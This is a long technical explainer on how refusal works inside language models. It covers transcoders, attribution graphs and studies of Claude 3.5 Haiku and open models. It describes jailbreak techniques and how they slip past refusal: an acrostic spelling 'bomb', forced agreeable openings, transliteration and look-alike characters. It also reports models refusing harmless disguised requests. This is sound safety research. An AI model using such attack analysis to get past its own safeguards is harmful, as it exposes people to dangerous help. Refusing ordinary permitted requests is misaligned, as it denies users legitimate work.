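People also had trouble recognizing what the features respond to. Three annotators saw the labels and most activating texts for 70 features, 40 of them from the search in Llama, and chose the types of harm each feature concerned. Their majority choices matched the types of harmful prompt that activated the features only 13.4% of the time. The low match rate is partly a problem with the comparison, because a feature can be active on a harmful prompt without representing the harm. The result still suggests that many features that affect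 refusal don't have an obvious role in it.

These results make it hard to describe refusal as a small circuit of readable features. Yeo and colleagues weakened refusal using only 20 features per category, but they set those features to negative values, which can compensate for features they left out. In Gemma, ablating far larger sets still failed to stop refusals on two-thirds of the prompts, although removing the single refusal direction usually stops them.

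A likely explanation is that many features each contribute a little to the same direction. Their effects would add up, so the model could lose some of them and still refuse, even without inactive backup features. Removing the direction itself could still prevent refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to fix this by training models to refuse through several directions, each able to trigger a refusal when the others are missing.

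## What an attribution graph is and what it shows about a refusal

Ablation can show that a group of features is necessary for a refusal, but not how those features depend on one another. An attribution graph estimates these dependencies for one prompt and one output token. Most of its nodes are features active on the prompt, and each edge shows how much one node adds to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which Anthropic published together with its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

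### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE describes the activation at one place in a model. Linking a feature before an MLP layer to one after it requires tracing the effect through the MLP. This is difficult because an SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. How much the earlier feature raises the later one therefore depends on what else is driving those neurons. A gradient measures the effect of a small change on one prompt, but a larger change or another prompt may give a different result.

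A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. It takes the MLP's input $h$ and predicts the MLP's output $m$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the feature activations, and $f$ sets the low ones to zero. These equations also describe an SAE, except that an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. Each transcoder feature has a decoder vector and an encoder vector, which is the direction it responds to. The signal from one feature's decoder vector to a later feature's encoder vector no longer passes through any neurons. If attention is held fixed, the first feature contributes its activation times a constant to the second, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether the second feature is active.

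With a separate transcoder for every layer, the same concept often appears several times, as a series of similar features that each activate the next. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this repetition. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, using a different decoder vector for each:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

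Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimize

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

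The first term penalizes errors in the estimate, and the second penalizes active features. Because tanh levels off, the second term mainly limits how many features are active rather than how strongly they activate.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder on an 18-layer model. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On an analogy about capitals, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. Short paths are easier to read and have fewer places where a missing feature can break the chain. But the original model may work through the steps that the cross-layer graph leaves out, in which case the graph is simpler than the mechanism it describes.

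### Making the copy exact on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. In the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at a typical token, and the normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%.

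A copy that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original refused a particular request. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record three things:

- The attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gives to each earlier position. The copy uses these weights instead of computing its own.
- The normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep their size under control. These too stay fixed.
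- The difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate, at every layer and token position. The copy adds this difference back as an error term.

The copy's output on this prompt now matches the original's exactly. The match is not evidence that the features are good, because adding back the error would restore the output even if the transcoder were useless. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. The copy can likewise respond differently from the original when someone changes a feature.

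### Nodes and edges

*Circuit Tracing* uses four types of node. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Feature nodes represent the features active at each token position. Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, and error nodes represent what the transcoder did not reconstruct. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

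The edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ is the source's activation times its direct linear effect on the target:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source's position to the target's. The weight $w$ is therefore large when what the source writes arrives pointing in the direction that the target reads. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

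$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

and the feature is active if $h_t$ is above its threshold.

These values are more precise than the estimates from attribution patching. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call the direct effects exact as long as attention patterns and normalization are held fixed. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph includes the information that attention heads moved between tokens but doesn't show why the heads attended to those tokens.

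### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to discard most of them. The researchers first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If a node receives 1.8 from one feature and −0.6 from another, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If a third feature supplies half the input of the first one, its influence through that path is $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. Adding up all paths of every length gives the influence of each node on each other node:

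$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ now holds the rescaled edges. Nodes and edges with little influence on the output are removed. At the default setting, this typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behavior explained by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default graph had 55 nodes and a looser setting kept 236.

The graph may still be too complicated to read, so researchers combine features with similar roles into supernodes. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for the answer. The members of a supernode should generally promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so they grouped the features by hand. A box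 labelled "refusal" in a published diagram is therefore partly the researchers' judgment. In the Claude study, Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before running the interventions, so the results could not influence those choices.

### Testing a graph in the original model

The edges describe the local replacement model, so they are only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, researchers change a supernode in the original and check whether the later supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts.

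Cross-layer features complicate this because each one writes to many layers. If a researcher added the change at each layer while the MLPs in between also reacted to it, some of the effect would count twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead use constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers at their original values plus the intended change. After the last layer in the range, the model runs normally, usually with its attention patterns still frozen.

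Within that range of layers, features can change only by the direct effects in the graph, so agreement there is no evidence that the graph is correct. Effects on features in later layers are a real test, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### Why graphs of refusals start from "I"

An attribution graph explains one output token, so tracing a decision to refuse requires a token that can stand in for it. Anthropic trains Claude to open refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues trace back from that first "I" and treat it as a good proxy for the initial decision. The proxy works if the model decides before it starts to write, normally opens its refusals this way, and would have opened an answer differently.

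These conditions seem to hold for the request in the next example, since an advertisement would hardly begin with "I", but they fail in other cases. Claude also began with "I" when it didn't know which sport Michael Batkin plays, so only the features further back in the graph, not the token itself, distinguish a safety refusal from an admission of ignorance. When Claude starts to answer and only later refuses, a graph of the first token explains the start of the answer, not the refusal. In the jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the refusal began with "However".

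Other models begin their responses differently, such as Kazei's Qwen model with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Instead of targeting a single token, users of the software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can target chosen token scores or a direction in the model's activations. A graph that targeted the refusal direction would trace what contributes to refusal regardless of the first word, though it would still be uncertain what that direction represents.

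### Bleach and ammonia

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude declined, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either substance alone, so neither word is enough to cause the refusal. The request doesn't mention any danger, so Claude has to know about the danger from training. This makes the request a better test of whether refusal depends on recognizing harm than one with an obviously alarming word.

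In rough outline, the simplified graph shows the prompt activating features for individual words, such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", and a separate group for cleaning with ammonia. These lead to a group for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, which also covers related household products such as vinegar. Other features represent that a human has made a request and that the assistant should reply. The danger group leads into a chain of three supernodes, the first for harmful requests from a human, the second for the assistant refusing, and the third for saying "I" in a refusal. The third promotes the output token. Lindsey and colleagues note that the boundaries between the three are fuzzy.

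The graph also contains a group of features for the assistant warning the user. The edges into this group from the assistant and refusal features are negative, so Claude's usual way of refusing suppresses a warning that would otherwise be appropriate. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that strong training towards the standard apology causes this, but they don't test it.

They then suppressed three of the supernodes in turn and let Claude write the most likely token at each step.

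| Features suppressed | Effect on other features | Claude's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Refusal and warning features both fall | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappears, but the knowledge of the danger remains | Closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant context | Refusal features fall and no longer hold back the warning features | Warns the user immediately |

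In the first experiment, Claude complied because the reason for refusing was gone. The researchers had suppressed the danger features on the prompt but not on the words Claude wrote itself, so once "bleach" and "ammonia" appeared in the advertisement, Claude could recognize the danger again and add the later warning.

The second experiment separates knowing that a mixture is dangerous from treating the request as harmful. Without the harmful-request features, Claude no longer refused outright, but it wrote a safety notice instead of an ordinary advertisement. The experiment also shows another limit of using "I" as a proxy. The first experiment produced an advertisement, but a researcher who recorded only whether the first token was still "I" would have seen much the same result in both.

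The third result is the most convincing because the graph predicted an increase, and damage to the model alone is unlikely to produce a clear and accurate warning about toxic gas. Two experiments that weakened refusal also had opposite effects on the warning features, which general disruption of the model wouldn't explain. The warning features weakened when Claude lost the information about the danger and became more influential when it lost the features that inhibited them.

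However, the evidence comes from one prompt and one reply per experiment, and the paper gives no comparison with random groups of features for this case. Although the researchers call the interventions ablations, they pushed the features to negative multiples of their original values, so setting them to zero might not have been enough. Lindsey and colleagues also chose the case because the method worked on it. By their estimate, their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

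### A threshold that the graph doesn't show

Claude will advertise either substance alone, which suggests that some feature activates only when both are present. As an invented example, suppose a "dangerous mixture" feature has a threshold of 1.0. The bleach feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.2 to the mixture feature, so its edge is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The ammonia feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.3, so its edge is also 0.6. Either substance alone gives a total of 0.6, which is too low to activate the mixture feature, but together they give 1.2, which is enough.

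| Request mentions | Total input | Activation if the threshold is 1.0 | Activation if the threshold is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ammonia | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An attribution graph contains only active features, so the graph for bleach alone has no node for the dangerous mixture. It shows features for cleaning and advertising, but not that the model answered because a feature leading to refusal was 0.4 short of its threshold.

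The graph for the combined request also can't show whether the mixture feature needs both substances or only one. The feature needs both if its threshold is 1.0 and only one if its threshold is 0.5, but the graph is the same in either case, with two edges of 0.6 and an activation of 1.2. An edge's weight can also differ from the effect of ablating the feature it comes from. With a threshold of 1.0, ablating the bleach feature removes an edge of 0.6 but lowers the mixture feature's activation by 1.2, to zero.

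Running the model on a separate prompt for each substance would settle the question. Ameisen and colleagues recommend such pairs of prompts for finding important inactive features, and they used one to compare prompts about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan. They also suggest looking for features that a single ablation would activate. In principle, that search could find backup features like those Prakash and colleagues proposed.

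Thresholds also limit what a model can compute in a single step. Suppose bleach and ammonia contribute $b$ and $a$ to a feature with threshold $\theta$, and a second dangerous pair contributes $c$ and $d$. If both pairs activate the feature, then $b + a > \theta$ and $c + d > \theta$, and so

$$(b + d) + (c + a) > 2\theta$$

At least one of the crossed pairs must therefore be above the threshold too, even if both of those mixtures are harmless. Ameisen and colleagues derived this constraint to explain why models that add numbers have features for particular pairs of digits, but it applies equally to chemicals. A feature that responds to every dangerous mixture and no safe one can't simply add up contributions from the ingredients. The model first needs features for particular combinations. Claude's graph fits this, since the features for this specific mixture come before the general ones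 for harmful requests.

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A trace of one refusal can show which features took part, but finding the rule for when the model refuses requires comparing many prompts.

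### Tools for open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the bleach-and-ammonia experiments, because the company hasn't released Claude's weights. But the method is available for open models. According to Anthropic, two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the *circuit-tracer* library, which computes graphs, displays them and runs interventions. Users can also make graphs in a web browser through Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. According to the joint report, users had made more than 7,000 graphs there.

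In 2026 the library works with these models, among others:

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | Per-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

An April 2026 release of Decode Research's *circuit-tracer* made the Llama 3 Instruct transcoders usable. The Gemma 3 set is probably the most useful for studying refusal, because it includes transcoders for the chat versions of the models. The library's demonstration for the chat version of Gemma 2 has to use the base model's transcoders, which may represent refusals poorly. The Gemma 3 transcoders are part of Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google DeepMind (2025) released partly to help study jailbreaks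 and refusal mechanisms. The collection also includes cross-layer transcoders.

Researchers can now also train their own transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, which many university groups can afford, but the cost rises steeply for larger models. A 2026 newsletter from Neuronpedia also announced graphs that trace attention, which earlier graphs left largely unexplained. They use methods from the research group OpenMOSS.

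Researchers have reproduced many of the original findings on open models, though Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that the mechanisms in small models are often less interesting than Claude's and that error nodes often block the important paths. Hanna and Ameisen have since used the method to study planning, rather than refusal, in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They describe this as the largest study of feature circuits in open models. Before the models wrote "a" or "an", features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", were already active, and ablating these features made the correct "an" less likely.

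A similar study of the bleach-and-ammonia request would need an open chat model that refuses requests about the combination but answers requests about each substance alone. Researchers could then compare the three graphs, repeat the three interventions with features set to zero, and add the random-feature control that the Claude experiments lack.

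## Harm recognized only after the answer has begun

When Claude refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, features representing the danger were active before it wrote anything. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a jailbreak in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply, then stopped and refused. Because the refusal circuit failed and then worked within a single reply, researchers can examine what changed in between.

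The prompt contained a short phrase of ordinary words whose initials spell "bomb". It asked Claude to put the initials together, explain how to make what they spelled, and answer immediately instead of reasoning step by step. Claude wrote "BOMB", then a sentence that began "To make a bomb" and gave some information. The next sentence began with "However" and declined to give details.

To refuse in time, Claude had to decode the word, represent the request, and act on that representation by refusing. Representing the request meant activating features for making a bomb, not just features for bombs. Saying that the model "didn't understand" the request could mean that either of the first two steps failed, and the evidence for each failure is different.

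### The direct request

For comparison, the researchers asked Claude plainly how to make a bomb, and it refused. In the graph for "I", the first token of the refusal, "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for dangerous weapon requests. These request features, together with features for a human asking an assistant for something, lead to features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote "I".

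The combination matters because people ask harmless questions about bombs and about making things. "Make" and "bomb" also occupy different token positions, so an attention head has to carry information from one to the other before an MLP layer can combine them. In the direct request, "make" comes just before "bomb", but in the jailbreak the verb is in the user's message and "bomb" first appears in Claude's reply.

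### Writing a word without representing it

The attribution graph suggests that Claude produced the correct first word without first working out the hidden word or recognizing the danger. For each word in the phrase, features for that word and for taking initials activate features that promote an answer containing that word's first letter. These pathways run in parallel and meet only at the output, where they add to the score of the correct word without having combined in a feature for bombs.

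For example, suppose each of four pathways detects one letter and adds 2 to the logit of any candidate word with that letter in the right place. The correct word gets 8, and a candidate with three correct letters gets 6. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, the correct word is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other candidate, even though nothing in the model represents the word as a whole.

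Claude's spelling errors are consistent with it not having identified the word "BOMB" before writing it. It almost always got the first three letters right, but after that it had roughly a 10% chance of making a mistake, such as "BOMH" or "BOMBO". A model that had already identified such a common word would presumably spell it reliably. In the graph, one group of features for the letter B did not promote the correct word, and Lindsey and colleagues connect this with the errors.

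The absence of a bomb feature from the graph is weaker evidence. The transcoder might have missed the feature, or the information might be in the error nodes. The method can detect a word that Claude is about to write. Elsewhere in the same study, it showed features for a poem's planned rhyming word before Claude wrote the line. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether Claude didn't plan the other rhymes or the transcoder missed the planning. Claude probably wrote "bomb" without first representing the word, but this is not certain.

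Some features related to harmful requests or refusals were active before Claude began to write. Two of them reached only about 2% of the activation they had on the direct request. Another reached 30%, but it was less specific.

### From the word to the request

Once the word "bomb" is in the reply, Claude processes it as input and no longer has to assemble it from letters. Features for bombs became active at this point, yet Claude went on to comply. The graphs for the next few tokens, "make a bomb", mostly show copying and simple grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. According to Lindsey and colleagues, compliance also depended partly on features for recipes, which the wording of the request activated.

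These graphs help explain why Claude wrote what it did, but not why it failed to refuse, because inactive features have no nodes. The researchers searched the decoded word for active features that might relate to harmful requests or refusals. They found two plausible candidates, at about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the direct request. The two features for making a bomb became active only a few tokens later, on the word "bomb" in Claude's phrase "To make a bomb", at roughly 80% of their activation on the direct request.

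The 30% and 80% figures belong to different features, so they don't show a single signal rising. The clearer change is in the features for making a bomb, which went from inactive to nearly their normal level once the verb and the noun were together in Claude's reply. The researchers hypothesize that Claude had represented a bomb and a request for instructions separately, and that its attention heads had failed to connect them. Restating the request made them easy to connect.

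To test this, they activated one of the features for making a bomb on the decoded word, at ten times its later value. Features for harmful requests became active, and Claude could refuse immediately. They also tried early-layer features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths. These raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost zero to at most 6%, but sometimes made Claude refuse before the next sentence.

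This comparison is the best evidence in the case study. It shows that Claude's refusal mechanism was available at the decoded word and could respond to a representation of the request. Strengthening the representation of the subject had much less effect, and the researchers tried many strengths, so a poorly chosen one probably doesn't explain the difference. But like other steering results, this one doesn't show what the feature does at its usual strength.

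The result from a harmless version of the prompt is consistent with the hypothesis. In its April 2025 notes, Anthropic reports that when researchers kept the disguise but asked how to detect a bomb, Claude again wrote the word, then answered in full. So neither the word nor the disguise was enough to make Claude refuse, even after it had completed a sentence. Verbs may matter in other models too, since Yeo and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks weaken harm features in Gemma partly by obscuring the harmful verb.

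### Waiting for the next sentence

After "To make a bomb", Claude did represent the request, so its failure to refuse there needs a different explanation. The probability that it would say "I" and then refuse was only about 5%. After the first verb of the instructions, about 30% of completions still avoided the specifics, for example by mentioning chemicals but declining to name them. Once Claude had named something specific, it rarely stopped. The researchers examined the plausible alternatives at each later position and found that Claude would very probably continue until a comma or full stop.

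Lindsey and colleagues explain this as a competition between refusing and completing a coherent sentence. The 30% figure suggests that coherence here means grammatical coherence, because Claude could refuse mid-sentence if the grammar allowed it. But Claude also became more committed to the content of an answer as it continued, and we can't separate the effect of that commitment from the effect of grammar using these probabilities.

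Claude started a new sentence twice after writing its first word, and it refused only the second time. Comparing these points with the direct request suggests that both the representation and the position in the sentence matter:

| Point in the reply | Features for making a bomb | Start of a sentence | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply to the direct request | Active | Yes | Yes |
| After the decoded word | Inactive | Yes | No |
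| After "To make a bomb" | About 80% of baseline | No | About 5% probability |
| After the sentence of instructions | Active earlier in the reply | Yes | Yes |

A new sentence seems to give Claude a chance to refuse, which it takes only if it has represented the request. However, this is based on only four points from two prompts, and the points also differ in other ways, such as how much Claude has already written.

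The graph for "However" shows features for harmful requests combining with features for a new sentence, such as those active on full stops. It also shows a second way of refusing, in which another group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes the usual "I".

The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero. When they froze the attention patterns, Claude still refused, but mostly did so directly instead of first saying "However". When they let the attention patterns change, Claude continued to comply instead of refusing.

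The graph could predict only the first result, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. It therefore identified some of the right features but missed their most important effect. The experiment shows that attention matters at the sentence boundary, but not which earlier tokens Claude needs to attend to.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives more weight to this later stage. It says that Claude recognized the danger well before it managed to refuse, and that features for grammar and consistency kept it answering. This is a reasonable explanation of why Claude finished the sentence of instructions, but not of why it began the sentence. The evidence for the role of grammar is also less direct than the summary suggests, because the published interventions changed the new-sentence features, not the features that favor a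 grammatical continuation.

Coherence can also help a refusal continue. When one version of the attack failed, Anthropic's researchers concluded that the opening words of the refusal had led Claude to keep refusing.

### Attention and features that stay inactive

In the earlier steering experiment, too, activating the feature for making a bomb at the decoded word caused a refusal only when the attention patterns could change. Both experiments that altered whether Claude refused therefore depended on something outside the graph.

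A later paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025), splits the score that determines how much one token attends to another into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. Applying this method to the jailbreak could show directly whether the features on the decoded word failed to direct attention to the instruction in the user's message, and whether that changed when Claude restated the request. The published examples cover other tasks, such as copying names, finding opposites and answering multiple-choice questions.

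Anthropic's notes from November 2025 show that refusal features can change attention in the same Claude model. Researchers gave it 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right answer in about 93% of cases, so Claude usually still had the information it needed. But a refusal feature interacted with harm features to reduce attention to the right answer, and suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

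The later multiple-choice result makes an attention-based explanation of the jailbreak more plausible, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, because the two cases differ. In the multiple-choice task, a refusal feature kept Claude from using information it had, whereas in the jailbreak, attention had to bring information together before Claude could refuse.

A harm feature might stay inactive because it receives too little input, as Lindsey and colleagues propose, or because other features suppress it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) investigates suppression by searching for transcoder features that are active when a model refuses but suppressed when a jailbreak succeeds. Claude's response to steering favors the first explanation but doesn't rule out suppression, because a tenfold activation could also overcome features that were suppressing the refusal.

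### Tests in other models

No published study appears to have traced the same sequence of features, from a decoded word to a restated request to a late refusal, in another model. Several studies test parts of the explanation, usually with single directions in a model's activations, probes (simple classifiers trained on those activations), or the model's replies alone.

#### Decoding a request and acting on it

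In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested ten open models on harmful requests in their usual script and in rewritten forms, such as Arabic in Latin letters. To check whether a model could recover the meaning of a rewritten request, Bin Safi showed it the request with four similar meanings and measured which one it assigned the highest probability. The model wrote no reply, so it could not refuse.

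Qwen3-4B identified the correct meaning of Arabic written in Latin letters in 78.5% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. But it refused only 5% of requests written this way, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. Across all valid tests, models refused 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they identified and 8.1% of the rest.

This is a clear gap between being able to decode a request and refusing it, but most of the models did not behave as Claude had. On average, 64.2% of the replies to Arabic in Latin letters were off topic. Only 1.0% of all 12,000 replies, including those to requests in their usual script, contained specific harmful content. Because the multiple-choice test supplied possible meanings, a correct choice doesn't prove that the model represented the meaning when it read the request normally.

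In another experiment, models rewrote the request in its usual script and then received their own version as a new request. Refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. For Gemma-3-4B on Hindi in Latin letters, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. Claude, by contrast, still didn't refuse after writing the decoded word.

The difference may be that the open models had written out the whole request, including the verb. That would support the explanation of Claude's delay. But their version was also returned to them as a user message, and models may be more likely to check a user's message than their own reply. A better test would have the model write the complete request at the start of its answer and then continue. If that worked equally well, the completeness of the request would probably matter more than who seemed to have written it.

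Bin Safi also compared the top 100 SAE and transcoder features between the usual and rewritten forms of a request. Their overlap was 0.21 to 0.54, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for paraphrases in the same script, so rewriting a request changes much of its representation. But the overlap fell just as much for harmless requests, so the drop doesn't show that the harm features failed. Overlap also can't show when those features become active.

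#### Continuing an answer that has begun

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* isolates the later stage of Claude's failure, in which a model represents the harm but continues anyway. Forcing four small open models to begin their replies with an agreeable phrase reduced their refusal rates on harmful requests from between 63% and 100% to at most 5%.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a probe at the end of the prompt still classified the requests as harmful. This was inevitable, because the reply comes after the prompt and could not affect the probe's result. Adding a harm direction to the first half of a short stretch of the reply brought the refusal rate back up to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout, while adding it to the second half brought the rate up to only 6%, even at double strength. A model therefore seems easiest to redirect early in its answer.

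The study also blocked attention from the early reply to the forced opening. In a base model, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. Because the base model had no trained refusal for the opening to overcome, much of the effect must come from the ordinary tendency to continue text in the way it began. This supports Lindsey and colleagues' account of the competition.

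Unlike the models in these experiments, Claude wrote the beginning of its answer itself. The stretch of reply in the experiments, which was the forced opening and 18 more tokens, is also too short to show whether these models, like Claude, become more likely to refuse when a sentence ends.

#### When the decision to refuse appears

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined refusals of unsafe medical requests by turning a model's internal signals into readable text. Signs that a request was sensitive appeared while the model was reading it, including in all six cases where the model later complied. Language about refusing appeared at that stage in 5 of the 14 cases where the model later refused, and in all 14 once it began to answer.

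The paper concludes that the model commits to refusing only when it starts to write. The separation between detecting harm and refusing seems sound, although the sample is small. The timing is less certain, because a model writing a refusal will naturally produce signals about refusing, and their absence earlier may mean only that the method missed a decision the model had already made.

Late refusals also occur when models carry out tasks with tools. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) distinguishes agents that refuse as soon as they read a task from those that refuse after a few steps. Longer contexts increased the proportion of late refusals, especially in Grok 4 Fast. This looks like Claude's delay, but the paper suggests another possible cause. An agent may be willing to search for information but refuse the harmful action that follows, so it could refuse late even if it had recognized the purpose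 from the start.

#### Refusal without recognition

A model may refuse a disguised request without recognizing the harm in it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on harmful and harmless requests with similar themes. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking characters and told the model that the text was encoded, it refused 99% of both.

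Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful encoded requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. The two models look similar on harmful requests alone, but only Qwen still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to a useful degree. Studies of delayed recognition therefore need to include harmless requests disguised in the same way. The detection question provides this control for Claude, but only for one prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the lost distinction with a probe but withdrew the result, so their study doesn't show what changed inside the models.

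### How far the case generalizes

In the same attack, replacing one word in the phrase with another that began with the same letter made Claude much more likely to refuse after writing "To make a bomb", even though the hidden word and the request stayed the same. The timing of the refusal therefore depends on details of the prompt that the simplified account doesn't explain.

A disguise can keep a model from representing a harmful request, and an answer that has begun can be hard to stop. These two general weaknesses are more likely to appear elsewhere. *JailbreakScope* tracked five models throughout their replies to seven types of jailbreak and found that attacks generally strengthened components that favor answering and weakened those that favor refusing. It did not trace individual features, so it can't show whether a representation of the complete request appeared late. Lindsey and colleagues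 warn that different jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms.

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the prompt told it not to reason before answering. Many newer models write a chain of thought first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the chain of thought influenced refusal in four open reasoning models. In models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence of the chain of thought could determine whether they refused.

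A reasoning model might therefore decode the word and restate the request before the user sees any answer. If Claude's delay came from failing to combine the verb with the hidden word, restating the request should make an early refusal more likely. But if the model begins its chain of thought by planning how to comply, that might create the same pressure to continue that Claude showed in its reply.

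## A refusal given for the wrong reason

Anthropic's researchers also tried a simpler disguise on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters, told Claude to put the letters together and asked how to make one. Claude refused at once, which is the result safety training aims for. But when the researchers traced the refusal, they found that Claude seemed to have a different reason for it than for refusing the plain request, and that it would also refuse a harmless question spelled the same way.

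The case comes from Anthropic's April 2025 notes and is based on a handful of prompts to one model. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting.

### An expected midpoint

The researchers chose this prompt as a comparison for the attack that hid the word in the initials of a phrase. Spaces disguise a word less than initials do, so they expected the prompt to push Claude slightly towards complying, but not enough to make it comply. The two disguised prompts would then be close together, and comparing their graphs might show which early features made the difference. Claude replied as the researchers expected.

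The graph for "I", the first token of the refusal, also resembled the one for the plain request, but it lacked one step. Claude assembled the letters into the word, which activated features for bombs and other weapons. These activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which promoted "I". On the plain request, the subject and the verb together activated features for making a bomb, but the researchers found no such features here. The bomb features directly activated the harmful-request features, and the verb "make" contributed only weakly, to one of the earliest harmful-request features.

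This is hard to reconcile with the successful attack, where Claude had the word "bomb" in its context and kept complying until it represented the request as one for making a bomb. If the subject alone wasn't enough to cause a refusal there, it is unclear why it would be here.

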